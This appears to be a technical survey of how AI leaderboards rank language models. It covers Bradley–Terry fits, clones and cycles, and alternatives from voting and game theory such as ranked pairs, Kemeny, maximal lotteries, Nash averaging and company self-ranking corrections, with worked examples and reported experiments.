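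Their proof starts from completely random choices and adds small cycles. In the simplest case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each slightly more often than before. Each model's total wins stay the same, so the totals don't reveal the change, just as a Bradley–Terry fit can't detect a cycle. Each cycle can run in either direction, so *k* separate cycles give 2<sup>*k*</sup> different violations. An analyst who doesn't know which violation to look for learns little until outcomes start to repeat, which takes a number of choices proportional to the square root of the number of possible outcomes.

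If all menus count, the minimum sample therefore roughly doubles with every two models added. It also quadruples when the violation is half as large. This is a lower limit for the worst case, and Seshadri and Ugander don't offer a test that works with so small a sample. An experiment that looks for one specific violation, such as a near-copy taking votes from the model it resembles, can use a far smaller sample.

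The minimum sample is also much smaller when only pairs matter. Twenty models have 380 possible outcomes on two-answer menus, and the minimum sample grows in proportion to the number of models. A test restricted to pairs is enough for two-answer arenas, and Xing applied this kind of test to Arena's votes.

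## Alternatives from voting theory and game theory

An arena can stop C from affecting the order of A and B by counting only the votes between A and B. In the earlier example, A beats B 55 to 45, A ties C, and B beats C 70 to 30. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first once C is added. Direct majority comparison keeps A above B however many copies of C are added, because no copy adds a vote between A and B. However, majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, and the arena needs votes on every pair of models.

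### Cycles and missing votes

The table shows a contradiction, with 100 votes on each pair of models. The margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's.

| Pair | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B wins 70 to 30 | 40 |
| A and B | A wins 62 to 38 | 24 |
| A and C | C wins 58 to 42 | 16 |

Every possible order puts some model above another model that beat it. The average win rate does not show this conflict. B has 108 wins, A has 104 and C has 88, so a joint fit puts B about 9 Elo points above A.

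AI systems can beat each other in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network (which estimates who is winning) won 70% of its games against a version that used its policy network (which proposes moves). The policy version won all its games against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups.

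Cycles can also arise by chance. If three models are equally good and no direct result is an exact tie, their majorities form a cycle one time in four, however many votes the site collects. Many cycles among the nearly tied models at the top of Arena's list would therefore be due to chance.

Collecting enough votes on every pair is also difficult. Arena's text board would need about 36 million votes to have 400 per pair, which is enough to establish a 55-to-45 majority. That is four times as many votes as the board had in November 2026. Sites also can't collect new votes on a model that its maker has withdrawn.

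Voting theorists have designed methods that follow majorities where possible and break cycles by a fixed rule. The simplest is Copeland's method, which ranks models by how many opponents they beat, counting a tie as half. In the table each model beats one opponent, so all three tie. Adding a copy of C would put B alone in first place, because B would then beat two opponents. The methods below break cycles more carefully, but any method that always returns a ranking must lack full pool independence.

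### Ranked pairs

Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs method, from 1987, sorts the direct results by margin and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the example:

1. B's win over C has the largest margin, so the method accepts it.
2. A's win over B comes next and contradicts nothing, so the method accepts it too.
3. C's win over A would complete a cycle, so the method skips it.

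The final order is A, B, C. If an exact copy of C enters, the method accepts B's wins over both copies, then A's win over B, and skips A's losses to both copies, so A and B keep their places. In general, adding an exact clone doesn't reorder the other models under ranked pairs, but adding a different model can. For instance, C ranks above A when B is absent because C won their direct votes, but adding B puts A above C.

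The protection is weaker on a live site because a copy collects its own votes. With 100 votes per pair, a copy of C would beat A by more than 24 votes nearly one time in five. Ranked pairs would then lock in that result before A's win over B, and A would fall from first place to last.

Another difficulty is that pairs on an arena get different numbers of votes, whereas all pairs get the same number when every voter ranks every candidate. For example, A might beat B 6 to 4 while C beats A 5,200 to 4,800. A's win is larger as a percentage, but C's is larger in votes. The operator has to choose which result the method should accept first, and that choice can determine the ranking.

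### The Kemeny rule

John Kemeny's 1959 rule chooses the order that agrees with the most votes. For each order, the table adds up the agreeing votes from the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C, in that sequence.

| Order | Votes that agree |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 62 + 42 + 70 = 174 |
| B, C, A | 38 + 58 + 70 = 166 |
| B, A, C | 38 + 42 + 70 = 150 |
| C, A, B | 62 + 58 + 30 = 150 |
| A, C, B | 62 + 42 + 30 = 134 |
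| C, B, A | 38 + 58 + 30 = 126 |

The winning order is again A, B, C. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, recount a statistical argument for the rule. If votes are noisy evidence of a correct order, as Condorcet assumed, Kemeny's order is the most likely to be correct. Condorcet also assumed that voters are equally likely to err on every pair, whereas Bradley–Terry assumes that they err less often when two AI models are further apart in strength.

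Under the Kemeny rule, adding a clone of one model can reorder the others. Suppose a copy of C enters. The votes between C and its copy split evenly, so we can ignore them. The order with A first, B second and the two copies last now agrees with 286 votes, while the order with B first, the copies next and A last agrees with 294. A drops from first place to last, although the votes between A and B haven't changed.

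The rule does have a local form of independence, in that removing the model in first or last place never reorders the others. If a better order of the remaining models existed, using that order in the original ranking would have improved it too, because the removed model would still be above or below all of them. In the example, removing C leaves A above B and removing A leaves B above C, but removing B, the model in the middle, puts C above A.

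Ranked pairs has the same property. It skips a result only when a chain of accepted results contradicts it, and a model that beats all the others in direct votes or loses to all of them cannot be in the middle of a chain. Adding such a model therefore cannot reorder the rest under either method. The Bradley–Terry fit does not guarantee this, since adding C reversed the order of A and B even though C finished last.

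Kemeny's rule is hard to compute for long lists. Sixteen models have about 21 trillion possible orders, which is why *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used an approximation to combine rankings from many games. That approximation is Soft Condorcet Optimization, from the 2024 paper by Lanctot and colleagues. It gives every model a score *s* and charges each vote for *i* over *j* a cost of

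$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(s_i-s_j)/\tau}}$$

The loss for each vote is close to 0 if the scores clearly agree with the vote and close to 1 if they clearly disagree. A smaller τ makes the change from 0 to 1 sharper, so the total loss approaches the number of votes that disagree with the order, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the loss for a vote that contradicts the scores keeps growing as the gap between the scores widens. Because Soft Condorcet Optimization caps that loss at 1, it can guarantee first place to a model that beats every other in direct votes, which a Bradley–Terry fit cannot do.

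### Maximal lotteries

Another approach lets several models share first place. It uses a game in which two players each secretly pick a model, and the player whose model won the direct votes collects the margin from the other. With the margins in the table, a player who always picks A loses 16 points a round to an opponent who always picks C. The only strategy that no opponent can beat on average is to pick A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against this mix, a player who always picks C gains an average of 16 × 0.5 = 8 points a round from A and loses 40 × 0.2 = 8 to B, for a total of zero.

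This mix is the maximal lottery. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. Adding a copy of C splits C's 30% between the two copies and leaves A's and B's shares unchanged. Removing a model with no share doesn't change the other shares. But removing a model that has a share can reorder the others. For example, A has a larger share than C, but if B is removed, the lottery always picks C.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, recommend maximal lotteries for comparing AI systems, partly because the method is consistent when data are merged. If the same mix of models is unbeatable in January's votes and in February's, it is also unbeatable in the two months combined, because its average results add up. No method that picks a single winner can both guarantee this and always choose a model that beats all the others whenever one exists.

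The main drawback is that shares don't fully rank the models, and most models on a long list would have no share. Lanctot and colleagues therefore sort the models into levels by repeatedly removing those that have a share and finding the lottery for the rest, until none remain.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues use nearly the same game, but the payoff is the log-odds that one model beats the other. They call the method Nash averaging, after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A model's rating is its average log-odds of beating a model drawn from the unbeatable mix.

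They illustrate it with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the stronger option wins 99% of the time, which gives log-odds of 4.6. The unbeatable mix gives each option a weight of one third, and every option has a rating of zero. Now suppose we add a second copy of paper.

| Option | Average over all four options | Share of the mix | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
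| Scissors | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second paper | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the plain average, scissors scores highest because it beats both papers, and rock scores lowest because it loses to both. In the mix, the two papers together still have one third of the weight. Rock gains 4.6 × 1/3 against scissors and loses 4.6 × 1/6 to each paper, so its rating stays at zero.

The two papers could divide their third in any proportion, and the mix would still be unbeatable. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even mix, the one with the highest entropy, and prove that it is unique. The choice doesn't affect the ratings here, but it does in other cases.

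In the earlier example, A beats B 55 to 45 and ties C. Always picking A is unbeatable, and so is picking A about 81% of the time and C 19%. If the ratings use the first strategy, A and C tie and B is 35 Elo points behind. If they use the second, all three models tie. Nash averaging would use the second because it is more even, so it would rate A and B equally even though A won their direct votes.

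Small changes in the votes can also make the ratings jump, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. If A won 51 of its 100 votes against C instead of 50, always picking A would be the only unbeatable strategy, and B would drop from a tie to 35 points behind. With only 100 votes per pair, chance could easily produce either result.

### Repeated prompts and many equilibria

Prompts on an arena can be near-copies of one another, just as models can. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ratings that resist both kinds of repetition, based on a game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and the better answer wins. The third player picks the prompt and is rewarded when one answer is clearly better. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, the rebel gets the worst possible payoff. A model's rating is how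 much the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

A game with three players can have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. Liu and colleagues compare this to driving on the left or on the right, where either works if everyone does it and nothing in the game determines which to use. They choose one equilibrium by having the players start with random choices and gradually become more selective. But clones affect this starting point. An even start between two options, A and B, gives each 50%, but adding three copies of B raises the combined share of B and its copies to 80%. They therefore developed a measure of evenness that counts identical options as one, which keeps the start at 50–50.

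They tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena's prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on every prompt. At first the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts, mostly ones on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank did not change. When they used the ordinary measure of evenness instead of their own, the equilibrium ranks changed too.

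This is good evidence that the method ignores repeated prompts, but the experiment doesn't test pool independence because the set of models stayed the same. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although rankings changed gradually when near-copies were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model, so the researchers warn against treating the ranking as objective.

The amount of data required is an obstacle for a public site. The experiment needed about 544,000 judgements for 17 models. With 427 models, one judgement per pair of models on each of 500 prompts would take 45 million judgements.

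Whether a ranking should ignore repeated prompts is also debatable. It should ignore them when a company submits the same prompt 500 times to hurt a rival, but when 500 people need help with the same task, their votes show what users want. Lanctot and colleagues objected in 2023 that evaluators cannot give important tasks more weight if the method ignores copies of tasks.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not need to choose an equilibrium by evenness. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a referee draws a combination of choices for all players and no player would gain by committing to a fixed choice instead. A model's rating is what a player would gain by always picking it, which is never more than zero at equilibrium. The method makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Several equilibria may achieve this,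 but they all give the same ratings.

In the three-model example, this procedure leads to always picking A, so B is 35 points behind A and C is level with A. Marris and colleagues prove that adding clones doesn't change the ratings. If the payoffs are win rates, adding a mixture of existing models, such as a service that sends each request at random to one of two models, doesn't change them either. A limitation is that C ranks above B in the example because it does better against A, even though B won 70% of the votes against C.

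### Tests on AI systems

In 2023 Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting methods with Nash averaging for ranking eight game-playing programs. They treated each of 54 Atari games as a voter that ranked the programs by score. All nine voting methods put Rainbow first, and only A3C changed its place relative to the others between methods. Nash averaging put four programs in a tie for first and used only four of the 54 games, because in this version an opponent picks the games on which the programs do worst.

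The researchers then added two competitors, a human player's scores and a program that pressed buttons at random. Under the voting methods, the original eight kept almost the same order. Under Nash averaging, one of the four tied leaders dropped out of the tie, and only one of the four games that determined the result stayed the same. So Nash averaging, though immune to clones, was still affected by other kinds of newcomers. But the test was easy for the voting methods, because the random program came last every time, and under several of these methods a model that always comes last cannot reorder the others.

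Results for 25 language models on the eight tasks of AgentBench were similar. GPT-4 beat every other model on more tasks than it lost, so every voting method ranked it first. Nash averaging put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 was not the best, and tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Soft Condorcet Optimization came close to Kemeny's order in the 2024 tests by Lanctot and colleagues. Across 865 sets of recorded rankings, the two orders disagreed on 0% to 4.3% of pairs on average, depending on the version of the method. In simulated tournaments, Soft Condorcet Optimization was more accurate than several alternatives when at least 59% of the data was missing. This is encouraging for arenas, where many pairs of models have never been compared.

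Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested ranking methods with and without clones in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. They simulated eight agents with a known true order and 50 tasks that ranked them in roughly that order. At each of 10,000 steps, a method compared two agents on one task, received noisy scores and updated its ranking. They then repeated the experiment with eight clones added, each a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen agent. The table shows the share of pairs among the original eight agents that each method put in the wrong order, averaged over all steps.

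| Method | Eight agents | With eight clones added |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elo, fitted jointly | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Copeland | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 11.6% |

The methods with a guarantee against clones did worse than Elo, and most of them lost more accuracy when the clones arrived. A shortage of data probably explains much of this. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs instead of 28, so if a method samples pairs evenly, each original pair gets less than a quarter as many comparisons. The experiment has no control with eight unrelated newcomers, which would separate this loss from the effect of cloning. The result suggests that a guarantee for unlimited votes can help little when votes are scarce. It doesn't show that Elo resists strategic copying,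 because random clones harm Elo less than copies a company chooses to help its own model.

On recorded Atari scores, Soft Condorcet Optimization had the lowest error (0.8%, against 1.1% for Elo and 1.3% for ranked pairs). The true order for these data is unknown, so the researchers measured error against Kemeny's order. This favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, which was designed to approximate that order.

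### Pluralistic leaderboards

The methods so far are all designed to produce one order that suits users as a whole. Haghtalab and colleagues ask instead whether the top of the list includes something for every large group. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same result for their two invented populations of users, ranking the six models alphabetically from *a* to *f*. In one population, whose users hold ten different rankings, the top three models include every user's favourite. In the other, 40% of users rank *f* first and *a*, *b* and *c* in the bottom three places.

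Their standard, local stability, requires that for every *k*, at most 1/*k* of users prefer any given model outside the top *k* to all the models in the top *k*. The alphabetical ranking fails this test in the second population because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third.

Haghtalab and colleagues build a stable list with an algorithm that selects models in rounds, each focusing on users whom the earlier choices represent badly. They prove that for a set of *k* models, at most about 16/*k* of users prefer the same model outside it. Turning these sets into a full ranking raises the limit to about 64/*k*. Since no share can exceed 100%, this limit rules nothing out for the top 64 places, where readers look most.

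The algorithm did much better than its guarantee in a simulation based on Arena votes from 2025. The researchers fitted a separate ranking of 20 leading models for each of 20 prompt categories, then generated users whose rankings varied around that of their category. When users varied little, the Bradley–Terry list broke local stability at the top four and the top five, and when they varied more, only at the top five. Two versions of the new method satisfied local stability at every list length and level of variation, though the version that did slightly better has no proven guarantee.

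The violations seem to come from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked first in two categories that together had 30% of the users, but the Bradley–Terry list placed it sixth. That share is above the limits of one quarter and one fifth, but below one third. In the larger category, the second choice was the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the list. Under local stability, those users count as unrepresented even if they would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

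The method also needs several votes from each user and must choose each new pair based on that user's earlier answers, so Haghtalab and colleagues had to simulate users instead of re-ranking Arena's recorded votes. In one run, the first version used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and at most 95. The second used 74,150, who made a median of 5 and at most 45. Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that each user has one fixed ranking, although a real user may prefer different models for different prompts.

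Local stability concerns how well a ranking represents groups of users, and it doesn't make the order of two models independent of which others are in the pool. Suppose a stable list for the second population has *a* first, *f* second and *b* third. If a new model is added that the 40% prefer to *f*, it can replace *f* as their representative, and *f* may then fall below *b* even though no user's preference between the two has changed.

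### The methods compared

For the methods that resist clones, the table assumes exact copies and accurate win rates.

| Method | What it withstands | Data it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of direct votes | Any added or removed model | Enough votes on every pair | A consistent order when majorities cycle |
| Ranked pairs | Clones, and any model that finishes first or last | Votes on most pairs, with comparable margins | Protection from other newcomers; scores that show the size of gaps |
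| Kemeny rule | Any model that finishes first or last, but not clones | Votes on most pairs | Protection from clones; practical computation for long lists |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | No general guarantee, but a model that beats all others stays first | Tolerates many missing pairs | Kemeny's exact order |
| Maximal lotteries | Clones, and any model with no share | Votes on every pair | A full ranking, unless repeated in rounds |
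| Nash averaging | Clones | Win rates for every pair | Distinct ranks for the leaders; stability when votes change slightly |
| Equilibrium ratings of Liu and colleagues | Clones and repeated prompts | Judgements of every pair on every prompt | Extra weight for common requests |
| Deviation ratings | Clones and mixtures of existing models | A complete table of payoffs | Agreement with direct votes among lower-ranked models |
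| Pluralistic leaderboard | No guarantee about the pool; it protects large groups of users | Several votes per user, on pairs chosen as the user answers | A single scale of quality |

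## Corrections that keep the Bradley–Terry model

An arena can make its ranking depend less on the pool while keeping the Bradley–Terry formula, by changing how much each vote counts, which votes it fits together, or which opponents it uses. Most corrections address only one cause of pool dependence, either chance in the votes or true win rates that break the product rule.

### Weighting models by how unusual they are

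In the standard fit, every copy of a model counts as a full opponent. Procaccia and colleagues, who proved that one copy can change which item comes first, also designed a fit in which copies share the weight of a single item. They imagine a space of all possible answers, with similar answers close together. An item's weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of this space that lies nearer to it than to any other item in the data, and the weights add up to 1. The fit then maximises

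$$\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\left[\,q_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+(1-q_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\,\right]-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i s_i^2$$

where *q<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of votes that *i* won against *j*, *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the share that the scores predict, and λ sets a small penalty that keeps the scores finite.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three items at three corners of a square with sides of length 1. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third item is added at a distance of 0.1, it gets most of that item's territory. The copy's weight is 0.395 and the original's falls to 0.025, while the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

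They proved that this fit is robust to approximate clones if every voter gives nearly equal value to items that are close together in the space. A near-copy then has almost the same win rates as the original and takes its weight mostly from the original, so the existing scores barely change.

The weighted fit orders items by a weighted average win rate. In the earlier example, A beats B 55 to 45 but falls behind B once C joins the pool. Adding a second copy of C widens B's lead from 24 Elo points to 53 in the standard fit. If the three models start with equal weights, the weighted fit keeps the lead at 24, because the two copies split C's weight. The method therefore protects against clones, but other new models can still reorder the ranking, as B still overtakes A when the first C is added.

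Procaccia and colleagues also tried the weighted fit on their descriptions of Paris, where near-copies had moved art ahead of romance in the standard fit. With the weights, each topic's average score was roughly the same with or without the near-copies. The result held for several definitions of the space, but it comes from one dataset, which they designed to show the problem.

The weights leave a copy's score as noisy as before, because a model's own weight multiplies every term in the equation for its score and cancels out. A company with two copies therefore still gets two chances at a high score through luck, a problem that the theorem's assumptions rule out.

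Applying the method to whole models is also difficult. Language models can place a piece of text in such a space by converting it into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. But a chatbot answers many different prompts, so an arena would have to compare two models' answers to many prompts and average the similarity. Two models can also write alike but differ in quality. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model won almost 65% of decided votes against the 8-billion version, so treating them as near-copies would violate the theorem's condition. A model with strange answers would occupy a large region of the space, and its results would weigh heavily in every other model's average.

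Companies could exploit this by giving their copies different styles. Hays and colleagues expect companies to similarly evade any attempt to detect clones, since they can make small changes to a model and the site may not have access to its parameters.

### Letting companies rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a method that needs no measure of similarity. Each company submits a ranking of its own models, including any copies. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest fitted score among the models its company ranked above it.

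Suppose one company ranks its models P, Q, R, and a rival has one model, S.

| Model | Company's own ranking | Fitted score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | second | 1,512 | 1,500 |
| S | only model | 1,506 | 1,506 |
| P | first | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| R | third | 1,490 | 1,490 |

Q's fitted score is higher than P's, which contradicts the company's ranking, so Q drops to 1,500, tying with P, and S takes first place. The company's ranking also breaks the tie, with P ahead of Q.

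If P and Q are copies of one model, entering both does not give the company a better chance of a lucky score. P keeps its fitted score, and Q cannot end up above it. The company must choose which copy to rank first without knowing which will be luckier, so its best final score has the same distribution as the score of a single entry.

You-Rank-We-Rank has to use the lowest score to remove the advantage of submitting identical copies. A similar scheme for conference papers, in which authors rank their own submissions, averages the scores that contradict an author's ranking. With two copies, averaging would still give the company an advantage equal to a quarter of the gap between the two scores. The two identical Aya-Vision entries finished 17 points apart, so the advantage would be about 4 points, compared with 8.5 under the ordinary fit and none under You-Rank-We-Rank.

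Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a company can gain only a little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. This holds whatever rankings the companies submit. The remaining gain comes from the new-competitor effect, because votes on the copies still enter the joint fit. The theorem assumes that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula and doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

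The method therefore deals with luck but not with disagreement among voters. If A, B and C in the earlier example come from three companies, no company has more than one model to rank, so the method leaves the fitted scores unchanged and B still overtakes A when C enters. The method also doesn't prevent a company from adding copies of a model that its own model beats unusually often, because the company can rank those copies below its own model.

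### When companies rank their models wrongly

If the companies' rankings are correct, the correction cannot increase the largest error among the scores. For example, if every fitted score is within 10 points of the truth, so is every final score. In the simulations by Hays and colleagues, the final ranking also had fewer pairs of models in the wrong order on all six boards, often tens fewer.

They then added random errors to the companies' rankings. The correction still helped for most error levels. It made the ranking worse only when the errors misordered about as many pairs as there were models on the board (roughly 300 pairs for 300 models).

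A company may also misrank its models on purpose. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model has a chance of leading a list. If the company ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will pull the open-weight one down too. The company can avoid this risk by ranking the open-weight model first.

One solution is to apply the correction separately to each list, using only the models eligible for that list. Hays and colleagues proved that a company that enters each model once then does best by ranking its models honestly, however few votes there are. The drawback is that two models may appear in opposite orders on the open-weight and main lists.

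In the basic method, if a company ranks a 1,400-point model above a 1,500-point one, the better model's score stays at 1,400 no matter how many votes come in. A variant avoids this by correcting only models whose confidence intervals overlap, since the intervals separate as votes accumulate. Its guarantee against copies is slightly weaker because confidence intervals sometimes miss the true score.

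A more serious weakness is that the theorem assumes all models enter at once, while companies add models over time. A company could enter a copy, look at its score, and then enter another copy ranked above it, repeating this until one gets a high score by luck. Because the top-ranked copy always keeps its fitted score, the method would not stop this. Hays and colleagues leave the problem open.

### Counting wins by strong models more heavily

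Fleisig and colleagues borrowed a correction from elections. Some elections in Kiribati use the Borda count, so adding weak candidates can change the result. Nauru instead gives one point for first place on a ballot, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Researchers cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that nominating extra candidates worked as a tactic for parties in Kiribati but seemed much less effective in Nauru.

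To adapt Nauru's rule to an arena, Fleisig and colleagues order the models by how many others each one beats in direct votes. The model in place *r* gets the weight

$$w_r=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

The correction multiplies each model's wins by its weight, then fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary fit, and setting it to 1 applies the full harmonic weights.

They tested this on the experiment that added, for each of 55 models, ten copies of the rival that helped it most. The last column shows how many of the 1,485 model pairs the weighting reorders before any copies are added.

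| β | Average rise from copies | Largest rise | Pairs reordered by the weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | about 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the average rise. A β of 0.5 is arguably better because it reduces both figures and reorders half as many pairs.

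Part of this protection probably comes from spreading the scores out. If votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying a model's wins by *w* adds 174 × ln *w* points to its score. When β is 0.75, the model in 19th place loses 72 more points than the model in 4th. Copies that would have lifted a model from 19th to 4th must then raise its score by another 72 points, unless its weight also improves.

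The weighted scores also no longer predict win rates. An even split between the models in first and tenth place would enter the fit as a 75% win rate for the leader. Adding copies of C can also change the weights, because a model that beats C also beats its copies, which raises the number of models it has beaten. That may be why the full harmonic weights did worse than the milder ones. The method has no guarantee, and the evidence for it is one experiment on one set of votes.

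Fleisig and colleagues also outline, but do not test, a fit in which similar prompts and answers share evidence. Repeating one kind of comparison would then affect the scores less and less.

### Adding terms for related models

Bakshi and colleagues weight all votes equally but adjust the formula for related models. One variant adds six parameters to the usual scores: a decisiveness multiplier and a tendency to tie for each of three relations (versions, sizes, and models from the same lab). Another variant replaces these relations with measures of how similar two models' answers are and needs four to six parameters.

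They tested the corrections on votes left out of the fit. They measured the error in predicted wins, losses and ties with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to the actual outcome. On a random fifth of the 2024 votes, the lineage correction reduced the loss by only about 0.1% overall, but by seven times as much for votes between related models. More flexible statistical models with hundreds of parameters reduced it by at most 0.02%, and did worse than the plain fit on pairs of AI models absent from the fitting data.

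Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting ties. Bakshi and colleagues kept about 95% of it when they used only the tie terms. The decisiveness multipliers alone still cut the gap between actual and predicted log-odds for related models from 9% to 4%.

It is less clear whether a correction learned from one period works in the next. Bakshi and colleagues took the multipliers from the 2024 votes, fitted new scores to 2025 votes between unrelated models, and used both to predict the 2025 votes between related models. The log loss of these predictions improved by 0.00014, with an interval from −0.00292 to +0.00168, so the test does not show whether the correction helped.

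The multipliers also tended to overcorrect. Across this test and three others within the 2024 votes, the actual log-odds were 3% to 11% larger than the plain scores predicted, but 5% to 12% smaller than the corrected scores predicted. A correction based on similar wording and formatting did better in 2025, reducing the typical error in win rates between relatives from 3.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Its improvement in predicting winners could again have been chance. Any such correction can improve predictions only slightly, since a 10% change in these log-odds moves a typical win rate by only about one percentage point.

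The correction hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, so it is mainly useful for comparing a new version of a model with an old one. In the earlier simulation of a lab testing a new version, the typical error after 1,000 votes against unrelated models is 3.0 points without the multiplier and 2.0 with it. Direct votes between the two versions are still more accurate, with a typical error of 1.5 points, and need no multiplier.

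### A separate ranking for every prompt

Splitting the votes into groups addresses disagreement more directly. In the earlier example of coding and writing prompts, the votes for each kind of prompt followed the product rule, and only the combined votes broke it. Splitting restores the rule if all votes within a group follow the same Bradley–Terry scores. If users within a group want different things, or prompts within it suit different models, the order can still depend on which models are in the pool.

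Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, take splitting to its limit by assuming a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for every prompt. No prompt has enough votes for its own fit, so they trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and output a score for each of 130 models. On 41,507 votes kept for testing, the trained model predicted users' choices better than the ordinary leaderboard did, by several times the margin by which the leaderboard beat a coin toss.

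They also built a service that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. It took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, 25 points above the previous leader. This is strong evidence that the best model varies from prompt to prompt, which a single list doesn't capture. The result doesn't show that votes on a given prompt obey the product rule, because two users can still disagree about the same pair of answers.

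Combining the prompt-specific scores into one ranking can bring back pool dependence. Frick and colleagues average the predicted win rates over a company's own set of prompts, then fit one new set of scores to the averages. They point out that these averages no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a third model can again reorder two others.

They also explore averaging the scores themselves. Apart from estimation error, the average gap between A and B then does not depend on C. In the coding and writing example, B would be 76 points ahead of A in every pool, even though A wins 54.5% of the direct votes, because B's larger lead on writing prompts outweighs A's lead on the more common coding prompts. Averaging scores therefore keeps the gap the same in every pool, but it can rank a model below one that it beats in most direct votes. It also depends on scores for lopsided results, which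 are hard to estimate accurately.

### What splitting costs in votes

The alternative, a separate ordinary fit for each kind of prompt, requires many votes. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a database query language, which made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and therefore about a million votes in total.

Even that would give only a rough order. If the ranking covered all 130 models, 5,000 votes would come to 77 per model, and a typical score would have a standard error of about 40 points. If SQL's share hasn't changed, Arena's 9.2 million text votes in November 2026 include about 55,000 on SQL. Spread over 427 models, the typical standard error would still be about 22 points, compared with 2 on the main list. Splitting therefore reduces reordering due to disagreement but increases reordering due to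 chance.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes a compromise where a site publishes a few rankings instead of one. The researchers divided about 89,000 decided votes and 19,000 ties on 52 models by language, language family, task and combinations of these. They fitted a ranking to each group with at least 50 votes, for a total of 389 rankings including the global one. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. Their algorithm starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes.

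Five rankings covered over 96% of decided votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. But this comparison greatly favours the five rankings, because a vote counts as covered if any one of them predicts it. Suppose users are evenly divided between models A and B. If one ranking strongly favours A and another strongly favours B, together they cover every vote between A and B, even if users chose at random.

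The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, and many groups had very few votes. Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 compared pairs, so 50 votes cannot connect them all. In the Italian creative-writing group, o3 beat one model and Llama 4 Maverick beat another, but no vote compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fitted ranking still ordered all four.

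The 96% figure therefore does not show that users fall into five groups, or that readers would know which of the five rankings to use. A better test would assign each new vote to a ranking by its language and task before looking at the result. Broad categories may still not be enough. Bakshi and colleagues gave models separate scores for 20 topics, but this did not remove the extra decisiveness between related models.

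### Scoring every model against one baseline

A benchmark can also remove the influence of newcomers by comparing every model's answers with those of the same baseline model. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do this with AI judges. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline, so adding or removing any other model cannot affect it.

But the order then depends on which model is the baseline. In the example where A beats B 55 to 45, B ranks first if C is the baseline, because B wins 70% against C and A wins 50%. If A is the baseline, B ranks last, because B wins 45% against A and C wins 50%.

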